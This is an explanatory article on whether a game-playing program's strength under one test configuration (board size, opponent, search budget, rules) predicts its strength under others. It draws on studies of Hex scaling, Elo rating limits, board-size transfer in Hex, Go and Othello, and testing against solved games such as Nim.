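# Does a game-playing program's strength on one test configuration predict its strength on others?

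## What a test configuration is and how playing strength is measured

A game-playing program is software that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or StarCraft. Researchers have long used such programs to gauge progress in artificial intelligence because games have fixed rules and clear results. The tests are narrow, however. A Go program usually earns its reputation on an initially empty 19×19 board, under one scoring rule, against opponents who are trying to play good Go. People then call the program superhuman at Go, which sounds like a claim about more than those conditions. How well a result from one set of conditions holds under others is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which condition changes and what the first result is meant to predict.

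A program's measured strength can change greatly with its opponent, even when the board, rules and starting position stay the same. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, which defeats human professionals and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. Most amateurs can beat the new program, but it wins more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

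### Configurations

A configuration is one fully specified version of a game task. Changing any of the following gives a new one:

- board size: Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a rhombic board, on 5×5 cells or on 9×9;
- starting position: chess from the usual array, or from an endgame with five pieces left;
- rules: Hex with or without the "pie rule", which lets the second player swap sides after the first move;
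- map or level: the same platform game with the gaps and ladders in other places;
- opponent: a human professional, a copy of the program itself, or a program built to beat it;
- search budget: no looking ahead at all, or several thousand positions examined before each move;
- interface: the board as a picture, as a text diagram or as a bare list of moves.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, has a formal version of a test configuration, called the context. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the context as a variable that is set at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the context determines where the episode can start, how the game responds to each action and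 what earns a reward. Starting positions, maps and rules fit this definition directly, and so does a fixed opponent, because for the program the opponent's replies are part of how the game responds.

Unlike the other items on the list, the search budget is a setting of the program rather than the game. It still belongs on the list because of how the programs work.

### Self-play and tree search

Many of the strongest board-game programs follow the design of AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying human games. An AlphaZero-style program uses a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and a value network, which estimates who is winning. Some programs keep the two networks separate, but most now combine them into one network with two outputs.

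The program uses the network to guide a tree search. From the current position, it follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimates of the moves that led there. The program repeats this process from the current position, and each pass is called a visit. After a set number of visits, it plays the move that the search ranks highest. More visits usually mean stronger play.

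Training uses the same search. The program plays against itself, then the policy part learns to imitate how the search divided its visits among the moves, and the value part learns to predict who won. The network plays better with search than without it, so each round gives the network a slightly better player to copy. By repeating this process, a program that starts with random moves can reach superhuman play.

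One trained network can have many playing strengths, so a claim about its strength is incomplete without the number of positions it searches per move. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) tested saved copies of networks trained on 9×9 Hex, letting them search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Larger searches substantially improved the same copy's results. Jones also found that ten times as much computing in training could replace about fifteen times as much search during play, down to the point where the program examines a single position.

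Self-play has a weakness that matters for other configurations, because all the training positions come from games between versions of one program. Wang and colleagues note that idealised self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and that real self-play tends to uncover the easy exploits along the way. But Go has roughly 10^172 possible states, and a real program trains on a tiny fraction of them, mostly those that its own style of play produces. The proof does not cover how the program plays in the rest.

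### Four meanings of "predicts"

Write S(program, configuration) for the score of a program on a configuration, whether that score is a win rate, a points total or a rating. To say that a score on configuration c predicts the score on configuration d can mean at least four things:

- the level carries over: S(P, d) is close to S(P, c);
- the ranking carries over: if P outscores Q on c, then P outscores Q on d;
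- performance follows a known curve: the configurations form a series of rising difficulty, such as growing boards, and a formula that fits the easy ones also gives the scores on the hard ones;
- the worst case stays near the average: the lowest S(P, c) over all the configurations in question is not far below the mean.

These can easily differ. The following table uses invented numbers for the percentage of games that three programs each win against a fixed opponent.

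| | Small board | Medium board | Large board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Program B | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Program C | 75 | 75 | 10 |

For A and B the level does not carry over, since each loses 20 points with every step up in board size. The loss is regular, though, so the third column can be predicted from the first two. A also stays ahead of B on every board. C's level is the same on the small and medium boards, so it looks like the steadiest of the three on those two alone. On the large board it drops to 10, while its average across all three boards is 53. A ranks above C on the small board but below it on the medium one, which is a rank reversal.

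*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple check of how much the choice of configuration matters in a table like this. The check is whether each score equals the program's average skill minus the configuration's average difficulty. If every score does, the gap between any two programs is the same on every configuration, and one configuration is enough to rank them. A and B alone pass this check exactly, because A always scores 10 points higher. With C included, the table fails. The averages would give C about 61 on the medium board and 26 on the large one, but its actual scores are 75 and 10.

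The relevant meaning depends on the use. Someone choosing between two chess engines needs the ranking and can ignore the level. Someone whose opponent picks the configuration needs the worst case, which is the hardest of the four to establish because an untested configuration may produce a lower score than any tested one.

### Elo ratings

Studies of two-player games often report strength as an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, the physics professor and chess master who devised the system for chess players. It turns wins and losses into one number per player. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then the score that A should expect from a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

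expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Suppose A is rated 1800 and B is rated 1600. The exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so A's expected score is 1/1.32, or 76 percent. After each game, each player's rating changes by a constant, often 16 or 32, times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a constant of 32, A gains about 8 points for beating B and drops about 24 for losing.

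Only the difference between ratings enters the formula. Adding 1,000 points to every player would change no forecast.

The rating system assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another always chooses paper and a third always chooses scissors, all three end up with the same rating. The formula therefore predicts an even contest between paper and rock, although paper wins every time.

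*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) reported a cycle among three real Go programs, in which each tended to beat one of the others and lose to the other. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one relying on its value network and the other on its policy network, and the third was Zen, an older commercial program. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the actual results with the predictions from Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five other versions of AlphaGo.

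| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

The forecast is wrong about the favourite in two of the three pairings. This happens because Elo ratings are fitted to make each player's total expected wins equal its total actual wins, regardless of which opponents it beat. The policy version has the most wins of the three programs because it won every game against Zen, so it gets the highest rating even though the value version usually beats it.

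Elo can also misrank players in a transitive game. In the example above, A is 200 points above B. If a third player, C, is 200 points below B, the formula makes A's odds against C the product of A's odds against B and B's odds against C, about 3.2 times 3.2, or 10 to 1. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, call this property additivity and show that a game can be perfectly transitive without it. For example, one player might beat both rivals 55 percent of the time, while the second player beats the third 95 percent of the time. The first player is the best head-to-head, but over one game against each rival it averages 1.10 wins to the second player's 1.40, so Elo rates the second player highest.

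How often cycles occur in practice depends on which players are in the pool. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, found no cycles among seven versions of AlphaGo but many among ten programs that played simulated two-a-side football. They also ranked 56 saved copies from one AlphaZero training run in chess. Later copies were generally stronger, but a copy from 86 percent of the way through the run ranked fifth, ahead of several with more training. For xiangqi, or Chinese chess, *JiangJun* (2023) reports that cycles among the saved copies of an AlphaZero-style program are most common at middle ratings and become rarer at higher and lower ones. Human chess records also contain violations of transitivity, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023).

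The xiangqi pattern fits a wider theory that games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises. If so, ratings should be most trustworthy at the top. Wang and colleagues read their result as evidence against this theory, because their program beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet ordinary amateurs beat their program. The two findings can be reconciled. Copies from one training run are all trained to play the game well, and they resemble one another. A program trained to beat one particular opponent plays differently, and a rating pool normally contains no such programs.

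A rating also measures strength only relative to the pool of players that produced it. Stockfish, a leading chess program, is rated about 3650 on one engine list, and the highest rating any human has held on the World Chess Federation's list is 2882. These two ratings can't be used to predict how Stockfish would score against that player, because hardly any games connect the two lists and each has its own arbitrary zero. The formula would convert the 768-point difference into an expected score of 99 percent for Stockfish, which may even be too low.

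The make-up of the pool can also distort comparisons within it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent of the time and A beats C 90 percent of the time. If near-copies of C fill the pool, games against them dominate the ratings of both A and B. The predicted rate at which A beats B then rises towards 89 percent, although the true rate is still 55 percent.

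The same problem affects any comparison between configurations. A rating of 2000 among programs on a small board can't be compared with a rating of 2000 on a large one unless some player of known strength appears in both pools. Jones solved this for Hex with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. He set its rating to zero on every board, so a program's rating measures how far it falls short of perfect play. Few games have a perfect player to serve as the anchor. Without an anchor, ratings can show whether programs rank in the same order on different configurations, but not whether they play at the same level.

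### Retraining and zero-shot transfer

A score on a second configuration can come from two different kinds of experiment. In retraining, researchers use the same method to train a new program from scratch on the new configuration. Jones did this with about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In zero-shot transfer, researchers run a trained program, unchanged, on a configuration it never trained on. *The Role of Diverse Replay* states the strict form of this rule, which keeps the test tasks out of the training set and allows no fine-tuning or adaptation before the test.

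Retraining on each configuration tests the training method, while zero-shot transfer tests how a trained program plays on configurations it wasn't trained on. Success at one implies little about success at the other. A method may produce an excellent player for every board size even if each player is useless on any size but its own. Jones's results would look the same if all his networks were like that.

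Many game networks cannot run on a board of another size because their final layers have one output for every possible move on the board they trained on. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, used networks that apply the same small filters at every point of the board and therefore run on any size. They could also move a network to a game with other rules by matching inputs that have the same meaning in both games, such as "a piece of the first player stands here". Where the new game had an input with no counterpart in the old one, they set its weights to zero for the zero-shot tests, so the input had no effect. A poor result may then come from missing information as much as from weaknesses in what the network learned, which makes failures of zero-shot transfer harder to interpret than successes.

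Fine-tuning, in which the old network gets some further training on the new configuration, falls between the two. Soemers and colleagues tested it separately. A good score after fine-tuning shows that the old training was a useful start, but it should not count as zero-shot transfer.

### Brittleness and hidden strength

A test on one configuration can overstate or understate a program's strength on others. A program is brittle if it plays well on the tested configurations but fails sharply on others that a competent player would handle. In the invented table, A falls from 90 to 50 percent as the board grows, but as far as anyone can tell larger boards are simply harder, so this drop alone doesn't show brittleness. C falls from 75 to 10 percent on a board where A and B still win 40 to 50 percent, which starts to look like brittleness. KataGo's losses are a clear case because the opponent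 that beats it loses to amateurs.

The usual test can miss brittleness even when the opponent is not hostile. A program can win from the standard starting position, which some researchers call champion mastery, without being able to find an optimal move in every legal position, which they call expert mastery. Good play avoids most positions, so a long run of wins does not show how the program would handle them.

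A program has hidden strength if it scores low on one configuration but shows more ability on another. Jones's Hex networks are a mild example. A network that can look mediocre when it searches one position plays much better when it searches a few hundred. A language model's harness, the software that shows it the game and turns its output into moves, can also hide strength, since the model may lose by misreading the board.

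Detecting the two errors requires different evidence. One bad loss on a fair configuration is enough to show that a program is brittle there. A low score could come from a weak program or from a strong one in an unsuitable test, and only a better result on a second configuration can show that the program is strong. If the second result is also poor, hidden strength is less likely, but a third interface or a larger search budget might still reveal it.

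## From small boards to large ones

Board size is convenient to vary because the rules stay the same while the game gets harder. Training on small boards also takes little compute, so if results on them predicted results on large boards, researchers could learn about large training runs from small ones. Results have been much more regular when programs were retrained at every size than when they were trained at one size and tested at another without retraining (zero-shot transfer).

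### Training a new program for every board

Jones saved about 2,800 copies of his Hex networks while they trained on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He rated the copies by having every pair trained on the same board size play 1,024 games. The training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time in total, because small boards need only small networks. A network with about 500,000 weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could reach perfect play on 9×9, while ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of AlphaZero for Go, has about 20 million.

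A single network's rating follows an S-shaped curve during training. The network starts out playing no better than random, improves steadily, and then levels off at a rating that varies between networks. To compare boards, Jones drew a compute frontier for each one, showing the highest rating that any of the board's networks had reached for a given amount of computing. He measured computing in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

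The seven frontiers turned out to be shifted and stretched versions of one curve, and Jones fitted them all with a formula that has five adjustable numbers. With b for the length of the board's side and C for the number of operations, the formula is

random level = 570 − 270b

climb = 510 log₁₀(C) − 430b − 4400

Elo rating = climb, but never below the random level or above 0

A score of zero is MoHex's level, and the best networks played about evenly against it. Ten times as much computing adds 510 points while play is still improving. Each step up in board size lowers the score by 430 points if the amount of computing stays the same.

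Setting the climb to zero gives the computing needed for perfect play: log₁₀(C) = (4400 + 430b)/510. Each increase of 1 in b adds 430/510, or 0.84, to the logarithm, which multiplies the computing needed by 10^0.84, or about 7. On 9×9 the logarithm is 8270/510, or 16.2, so perfect play takes about 2×10^16 operations. The other figures in this table are calculated the same way.

| Board | Elo rating of random play | Operations before play improves on random | Operations for perfect play |
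|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5×10^10 | 1×10^11 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2×10^11 | 7×10^12 |
| 7×7 | −1320 | 9×10^11 | 3×10^14 |
| 9×9 | −1860 | 4×10^12 | 2×10^16 |

The formula predicts that 10^14 operations per board are enough for perfect play on every board up to 6×6. With the same number of operations on 7×7, the best program would fall 270 points short of perfect play and win about 17 percent of its games against a perfect player. On 9×9 it would fall 1,130 points short and win about one game in 670. The level of play on 6×6 is therefore a very poor guide to the level on 9×9, but the formula gives a good idea of how large the drop will be.

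Jones also fitted the formula to the smallest boards alone and compared its predictions with the frontiers of the larger boards. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit. In Hex, then, small experiments could forecast the results of experiments that needed orders of magnitude more compute.

The formula also keeps the gap between two computing budgets the same on every board where ratings are still rising at both budgets. The larger budget leads by 510 points for each factor of ten, because a bigger board lowers both ratings equally. This is the additive pattern under which one configuration is enough to rank programs. Doubling the computing adds 154 points, which corresponds to a score of about 70 percent. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and points out that a much simpler contest would give the same result. If each player draws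 one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws wins two times in three. Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

The rate at which the required compute grows is less certain than the shape of the curve. In case cycles had distorted the ratings, Jones ran a second evaluation in which each copy played 64,000 games against one top-rated program. The frontiers were noisier but had a similar shape. However, their fitted coefficients imply that perfect play takes about 10 times as much compute with each increase in board size, rather than 7 times. Over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, sevenfold growth multiplies the compute by about 115,000 and tenfold growth by a million. This uncertainty would hardly affect a forecast one or two sizes ahead, but using the wrong rate to forecast from 9×9 to 19×19 would add an error of a further factor of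 almost 40.

Two other figures in Jones's text disagree with his printed coefficients. He writes that the computing needed to improve on random play grows fourfold with each step up in board size, but the coefficients give 10^(160/510), or about twofold. He also writes that the distance between random and perfect play grows by 500 points per step, but the formula gives 270. The formula's figure is probably correct, since Jones elsewhere puts the distance on 9×9 at about 2,000 points, close to the 1,860 in the table. His sevenfold figure for perfect play agrees with the coefficients.

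The study predicts the best result that a method can achieve with a given amount of computing, not how well any particular network will play. A frontier takes the maximum over many training runs, so someone who trains just one network should expect it to fall below the frontier. The study also does not test zero-shot transfer, since every point on the curves comes from a program trained for the board it was tested on.

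The range of boards is also narrow. Hex players normally use 11×11 or larger boards, on which the formula predicts that perfect play would take about 8×10^17 operations or more. Jones could not have checked this prediction against MoHex, which plays perfectly only on boards up to 9×9.

### Larger networks that played worse

Before the experiment, Jones thought ratings might jump at some board size or amount of computing, for example if a network suddenly learned a key strategy. He found no jumps, but warned that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) gives a reason to take this warning seriously. Neumann and Gros varied the size of the network instead of the board, and in two of their four games the larger networks eventually played worse.

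In Connect Four and Pentago, players add pieces to an empty board and try to form a line. Playing strength in both games rose smoothly with the number of weights, and the largest Connect Four networks came close to optimal play. In checkers and Oware, an African board game in which players capture seeds, ratings also rose smoothly at first but fell beyond a certain network size. Other Oware networks with different training settings achieved higher ratings, so the networks whose ratings fell had not reached perfect play.

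Neumann and Gros trace the reversal to the positions in the networks' training data. Connect Four games start from the same position and then diverge, so the most frequent positions are openings. In checkers and Oware, pieces leave the board during play, and many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. Some of these endings therefore appear in the data about as often as openings do.

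The larger Oware networks predicted the winner more accurately in late positions but less accurately in early ones. The loss mattered more than the gain, because near the end of a game so few moves remain that the tree search can find the best one with little help from the network, whereas opening play depends heavily on the network's evaluations. The largest network's accuracy on openings improved early in training and later declined, while its accuracy on endings kept rising, which suggests that it forgot some of what it had learned about openings.

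This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Removing all the late positions from the training data did not fix the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in checkers. The reversal is still a problem for extrapolation, because a curve fitted to the small Oware networks would have predicted stronger large ones. In Hex, as in Connect Four and Pentago, players only add pieces, so this failure is unlikely in the game Jones chose.

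In another Connect Four result, the networks made their smallest errors on the positions that came up most often in training, even though these were the hardest to solve by search. They made larger errors on rare positions that were much simpler, so familiarity mattered more than difficulty. A smaller board may likewise be easier for people and search programs but still hard for a network that was never trained on one.

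### Running one network on two board sizes

A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each link between an input and an output, so it works on only one board size. A layer trained on a 9×9 board would need weights for 88 more cells on a 13×13 board.

A convolutional layer avoids this problem by using the same small filters at every cell. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3×3, that might respond to a pair of stones with a gap between them, wherever they are on the board. But each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so it takes many layers to combine information from distant cells.

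The policy output can easily be independent of board size. A convolutional layer gives every cell one number, and the program turns these numbers into probabilities, however many there are. The value output is harder because it has to reduce the whole board to a single estimate of who is winning. A fully connected layer here ties the network to one board size. Global pooling avoids this by taking the average or maximum of each feature over the whole board, which produces the same number of values for any board size.

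Graph networks are another way to handle different board sizes. They treat each cell as a point linked to its neighbours and apply the same calculation at every point. Tan and Motani (2022) note in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* that Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021) built such a network into AlphaZero to make it work across board sizes.

All these designs let the network run, but they don't guarantee that its outputs will be accurate. A pattern that decides the game on a small board may matter little on a large one, and an average over 169 cells can mean something different from an average over 81.

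### Hex networks between 9×9 and 13×13

In *A Transferable Neural Network for Hex* (2018), Gao, Yan and colleagues tested how much of a network's skill carries over to a different board size. Their network had more than 185,000 weights. Only the final layer of the value output depended on board size, with one weight per cell, or 169 on a 13×13 board. A third output estimated the value of each possible move separately and worked on any board size. On a new board size, the program used these move values instead of the ordinary value output.

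The researchers trained one version of the network on 13×13 games and another on 9×9 games, all played by existing Hex programs. They put each network into the tree search of MoHex 2.0 and played the result against the original MoHex 2.0, with 10,000 simulations per move on both sides. Each match used every possible opening move twice, once for each player, for a total of 162 games on 9×9 and 338 on 13×13. The table gives the percentage of games won by the networks after 100 passes through the training data.

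| Network | 9×9 | 10×10 | 11×11 | 12×12 | 13×13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 13×13 | 67.9 | 72.5 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 74.9 |
| Trained on 9×9 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 65.7 | 58.0 | 54.1 |
| Trained on 9×9, without its move values | 68.5 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 67.4 | 63.5 |

The network trained on the large board kept most of its advantage on smaller ones. The network trained on 9×9 did well on 10×10 but lost ground with each further increase in size. On 13×13 it won 54.1 percent of its games, compared with 74.9 percent for the network trained on that size. Both networks played the same opponent, so the gap of about 21 points is a fair measure of how much weaker the 9×9 network was on that board.

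Gao and colleagues conclude that the 9×9 network beats MoHex 2.0 even on 13×13, but the evidence is weak. With 338 games, chance alone could move the win rate by about five percentage points either way. Also, all eight earlier versions they tested, saved after 10 to 80 passes through the data, won fewer than half their games on 13×13.

The 13×13 network has a clear advantage on the three largest boards, but the order on 9×9 and 10×10 depends on which saved version one picks. In the table, the 9×9 network scores higher on those two boards, an apparent rank reversal. In the versions saved after 90 passes, the 13×13 network was ahead on all five boards.

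For the games in the bottom row of the table, the researchers switched off the network's move values and evaluated positions with MoHex's own method, which plays out quick games using known patterns. The 9×9 network then did slightly worse on 9×9 and 10×10 but better on all the larger boards, rising from 54.1 to 63.5 percent on 13×13. Its move suggestions were still useful on the larger boards, but its estimates of who was winning had become less reliable than MoHex's playouts.

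This makes sense in Hex, where a good local move often looks the same on a board of any size, but winning requires a chain across the whole board. MoHex's playouts may also have been unusually good on 13×13 because its developers tuned them mostly on games of that size.

Further training removed most of the disadvantage. Gao and colleagues continued training the 9×9 network on 13×13 games. After 10 passes through the data, it won 72.4 percent of its games against MoHex 2.0 on 13×13. A network that started from random weights needed more than 40 passes to reach that level. So the first network had learned a good deal on the small board that was useful on the large one, although its zero-shot score there was barely above even.

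### Equal scores at home, unequal scores away

Fujita (2024), in *AlphaViT*, repeated this kind of test in three games with a different type of network, the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A transformer takes its input as a list of items, and the list can vary in length. Fujita's networks turn each part of the board into an item, so a larger board gives a longer list. Each network learned by AlphaZero-style self-play on either a small or a large board, then played on both.

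The table shows Elo ratings for AlphaViT, the strongest of Fujita's three designs overall. For comparison, it includes a tree search that runs 400 simulations per move and evaluates positions by playing random games instead of using a network. Ratings cannot be compared across rows because each board has its own pool of games.

| Board | AlphaViT trained on the large board | AlphaViT trained on the small board | Plain search |
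|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four 7×6 | 1846 | 1202 | 1516 |
| Connect Four 5×4 | 1517 | 1751 | 1563 |
| Gomoku 9×9 | 1966 | 1553 | 1161 |
| Gomoku 6×6 | 1645 | 1764 | 1680 |
| Othello 8×8 | 2017 | 1482 | 1373 |
| Othello 6×6 | 1819 | 1963 | 1579 |

In every game, the network trained on a given board size beats the one trained on the other size. The gap is much larger when a network moves up to the larger board. In Othello, the network trained on 6×6 is 535 points behind on 8×8, for an expected score of about 4 percent against the network trained there. The network trained on 8×8 is only 144 points behind on 6×6, for an expected score of about 30 percent.

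Part of this difference could be an artefact in the other two games, because ratings are closer together on their small boards. In Connect Four, AlphaZero leads a random player by 1,358 points on the large board but only 730 on the small one. In Othello the two leads are almost the same, 1,213 and 1,160 points, so the comparison is fairer. There, as in Hex, moving up is harder than moving down.

The ranking also clearly reverses in Connect Four. The network trained on 5×4 is nearly 190 points stronger than the plain search on that board but more than 300 points weaker on 7×6. Fujita's table is inconsistent about the plain searches on 7×6, and the correct rating for the one compared here may be 1278 instead of 1516, which is still above the network's 1202.

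A large lead on one board can also disappear on a smaller one. The large-board Gomoku network is about 800 rating points stronger than the plain search on 9×9, but the two are roughly level on 6×6. The search catches up partly because 400 simulations cover much more of a small game.

Comparing Fujita's three network designs shows how poorly a score on the training board predicts transfer. He trained all three on 6×6 Gomoku, where they finished with ratings of 1764, 1779 and 1771. The confidence intervals overlap, so the 6×6 results give no reason to prefer any of them. On 9×9 their ratings were 1553, 1519 and 977, which put the third network more than 540 points behind the other two.

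Something similar happened in Othello when networks moved from a large board to a smaller one. One AlphaViT network learned only Othello on the 8×8 board, and another learned Othello, Connect Four and Gomoku together, all on their large boards. On 8×8 Othello their ratings were 2017 and 1910, a modest gap. On 6×6 their ratings were 1819 and 1090, so the single-game network should beat the other more than 98 percent of the time. The three-game network rated below even a plain search with 100 simulations on the smaller board.

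Training on several games did not always hurt, since the same two kinds of network were about equal on 6×6 Gomoku. Fujita reports one network for each combination of design and training board, so some of these differences may come from luck in training. But if luck can produce a gap of several hundred points that doesn't show up on the home board, the home score is no safer as a predictor.

Fujita also tried fine-tuning. Networks that started from weights learned on a small board improved faster on the large board and ended up stronger, especially in Gomoku. As in Hex, training on the small board helped even where the network played the large board poorly before fine-tuning.

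### Moving one blocked square

A change much smaller than a new board size can hurt a program's play. Tan and Motani designed Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, a game played on a 7×7 board with one square blocked by a "brick". Whoever gets four in a row first wins, and if the board fills up without a line, the second player wins. The player who moves first can force a win wherever the brick is.

Tan and Motani trained an AlphaZero-style program by self-play for two weeks with the brick in the central square. They then moved the brick one square diagonally and ran a 100-round tournament. The other entrants included plain tree searches with 1,000 and 10,000 simulations per move, and a program that looked two moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by hand-written rules. All of these methods could win as first player with the brick in the centre, but only the AlphaZero-style program failed to do so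 after the brick was moved.

The comparison between methods is somewhat unfair, because the plain searches had learned nothing from the central brick that they would need to unlearn when it moved, and people who understood the game wrote the rules by hand. The result is still striking as a test of the trained program. The program had a separate input that marked the brick's position, but this input was identical in every training game. Tan and Motani added reflected copies of the positions to the training data, but a central brick stays in the centre when the board is reflected, so the network had no opportunity to learn what a brick elsewhere would mean.

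Extra search did not reliably fix the problem. The researchers let the program use 1,000 simulations per move instead of the 100 it had used in training, but this was not enough for some brick positions. Training with the brick in more places helped. Programs that had seen at least two starting positions coped better with new ones, and they continued to improve as the variety grew.

### Training on many sizes at once

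KataGo applies the same remedy to board size. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) describes training a single set of weights on all square boards from 9×9 to 19×19. Each self-play game used a random size. Larger boards came up more often because they take more data to learn, and Wu made 19×19 more frequent still because people play on it most. Its share of the games began at 37.5 percent and later rose to two-thirds.

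For efficiency, a program that mixes board sizes processes many positions at once in grids of equal size, so a 9×9 board occupies one corner of a 19×19 grid and the rest is empty. The convolutional filters near the edge of the small board produce non-zero values in the empty part, and the next layer would process them as real features. Wu prevents this with a mask that marks the cells on the board. After each operation, the program resets everything outside the mask to zero, so the network computes exactly what it would on a true 9×9 grid.

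KataGo also uses global pooling, which it adjusts for board size. For each feature, the network receives the average over the board, the maximum, and the average multiplied by (B − 14)/10, where B is the length of the side. The multiplier is zero on a 14×14 board, negative on smaller boards and positive on larger ones. This gives the network a simple way to treat the same average differently on different boards, which would be hard without such an input.

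To measure how much training on many board sizes reduces strength on one of them, Wu trained another version only on 19×19 and compared the two on that board. The 19×19-only version learned slightly more slowly at first but later became slightly stronger, and its lead was still growing when the run ended. Wu suggests that patterns from small boards help early in training, when much of what the network has to learn applies to every size. Later, the different sizes may compete for the network's limited capacity.

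In another experiment, Wu removed most of the global pooling, and the network learned faster at the very start but more slowly afterwards. He hypothesizes that it started faster because a network that can easily tell board sizes apart carries over less from one to another.

KataGo still reached a professional level with one network. In 2019 its final version won 226 of 500 games on 19×19 against a version of Leela Zero, another open Go program, that Wu judged to be as strong as a strong professional or slightly stronger. He measured Elo ratings only on 19×19, so his experiments show how training on small boards affects play on the large one, but not how KataGo's strength on 9×9 or 13×13 compares with that of a program trained only on that size.

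They also do not test zero-shot transfer, because KataGo had trained on every size from 9×9 to 19×19. Its good play on 13×13 is therefore less surprising than it would be from a network trained only on 9×9. A 21×21 board would be a zero-shot test because it is outside the range of sizes used in training.

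## Strong players checked against perfect play

In a solved game, a computer has worked out the result of perfect play from every position. Researchers can therefore start a program from any position, including those its own play would avoid, and mark its move right or wrong. Each starting position is a new configuration with a known answer.

In chess, moves can be checked against tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts them with ordinary chess engines, which find strong moves in any position but can rarely guarantee that a move is best. Grading moves with an engine would therefore measure agreement with another player that can make mistakes.

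An early test of this kind used Awari, a form of Oware. The Register (2002) reported that John Romein and Henri Bal had solved the game by computing the best move and outcome for all 889,063,398,406 positions. They then checked Marvin and Softwari, the top programs of the time, against their solution. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that people had assumed both programs were almost perfect, but they chose a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time. The standard was strict, since any move that led to fewer captures than possible counted as wrong.

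### Nim and the nim-sum

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, used Nim, a game in which a short calculation gives the right move. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter on the board wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in any position, unlike chess, where each player can move only pieces of one colour.

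You can tell who is winning from the nim-sum, which you find by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. The nim-sum has a 1 under every column with an odd count and a 0 under the others. If it is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making it zero. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9.

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
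|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Three columns have an odd number of 1s, so the player to move can win. The winning move must flip the 8s, 2s and 1s digits of one heap. Only the heap of nine has a 1 in the 8s column, and flipping those three digits changes it from 1001 to 0010, or 2. The only winning move is therefore to take seven counters from that heap.

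The method works because every move changes exactly one heap. If all the columns are even, any move makes at least one of them odd, and the other player can always make them even again. The empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps making the columns even takes the last counter.

### Rising ratings without good moves

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program separately on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps started at sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on, up to 13 on the largest board. They used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory, because such a network can in principle track whether a count is odd or even.

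An Elo rating measured the program's progress against its own earlier versions. The nim-sum provided a check on the policy network's top-ranked move and the value network's estimate of who was winning.

| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Self-play rating | rose quickly | rose slowly | rose, then stalled |
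| Policy network's move choice | far better than random | closer to random | almost the same as random |
| Value network's accuracy | 90% | over 60% | about 50% |

The accuracy figures in the last row are hard to interpret because most Nim positions are wins for the player to move. According to the nim-sum, these wins make up 90 percent of positions on the five-heap board and 92 to 94 percent on the larger two. A network that always answered "winning" would therefore score 90 percent on five heaps, the same as this network. Zhou and Riis tested every five-heap position but only 10,000 random positions on each larger board. Unless they balanced those samples, the seven-heap network did much worse than it would have by always answering "winning". The results for move choice are easier to trust because they include a random player for comparison.

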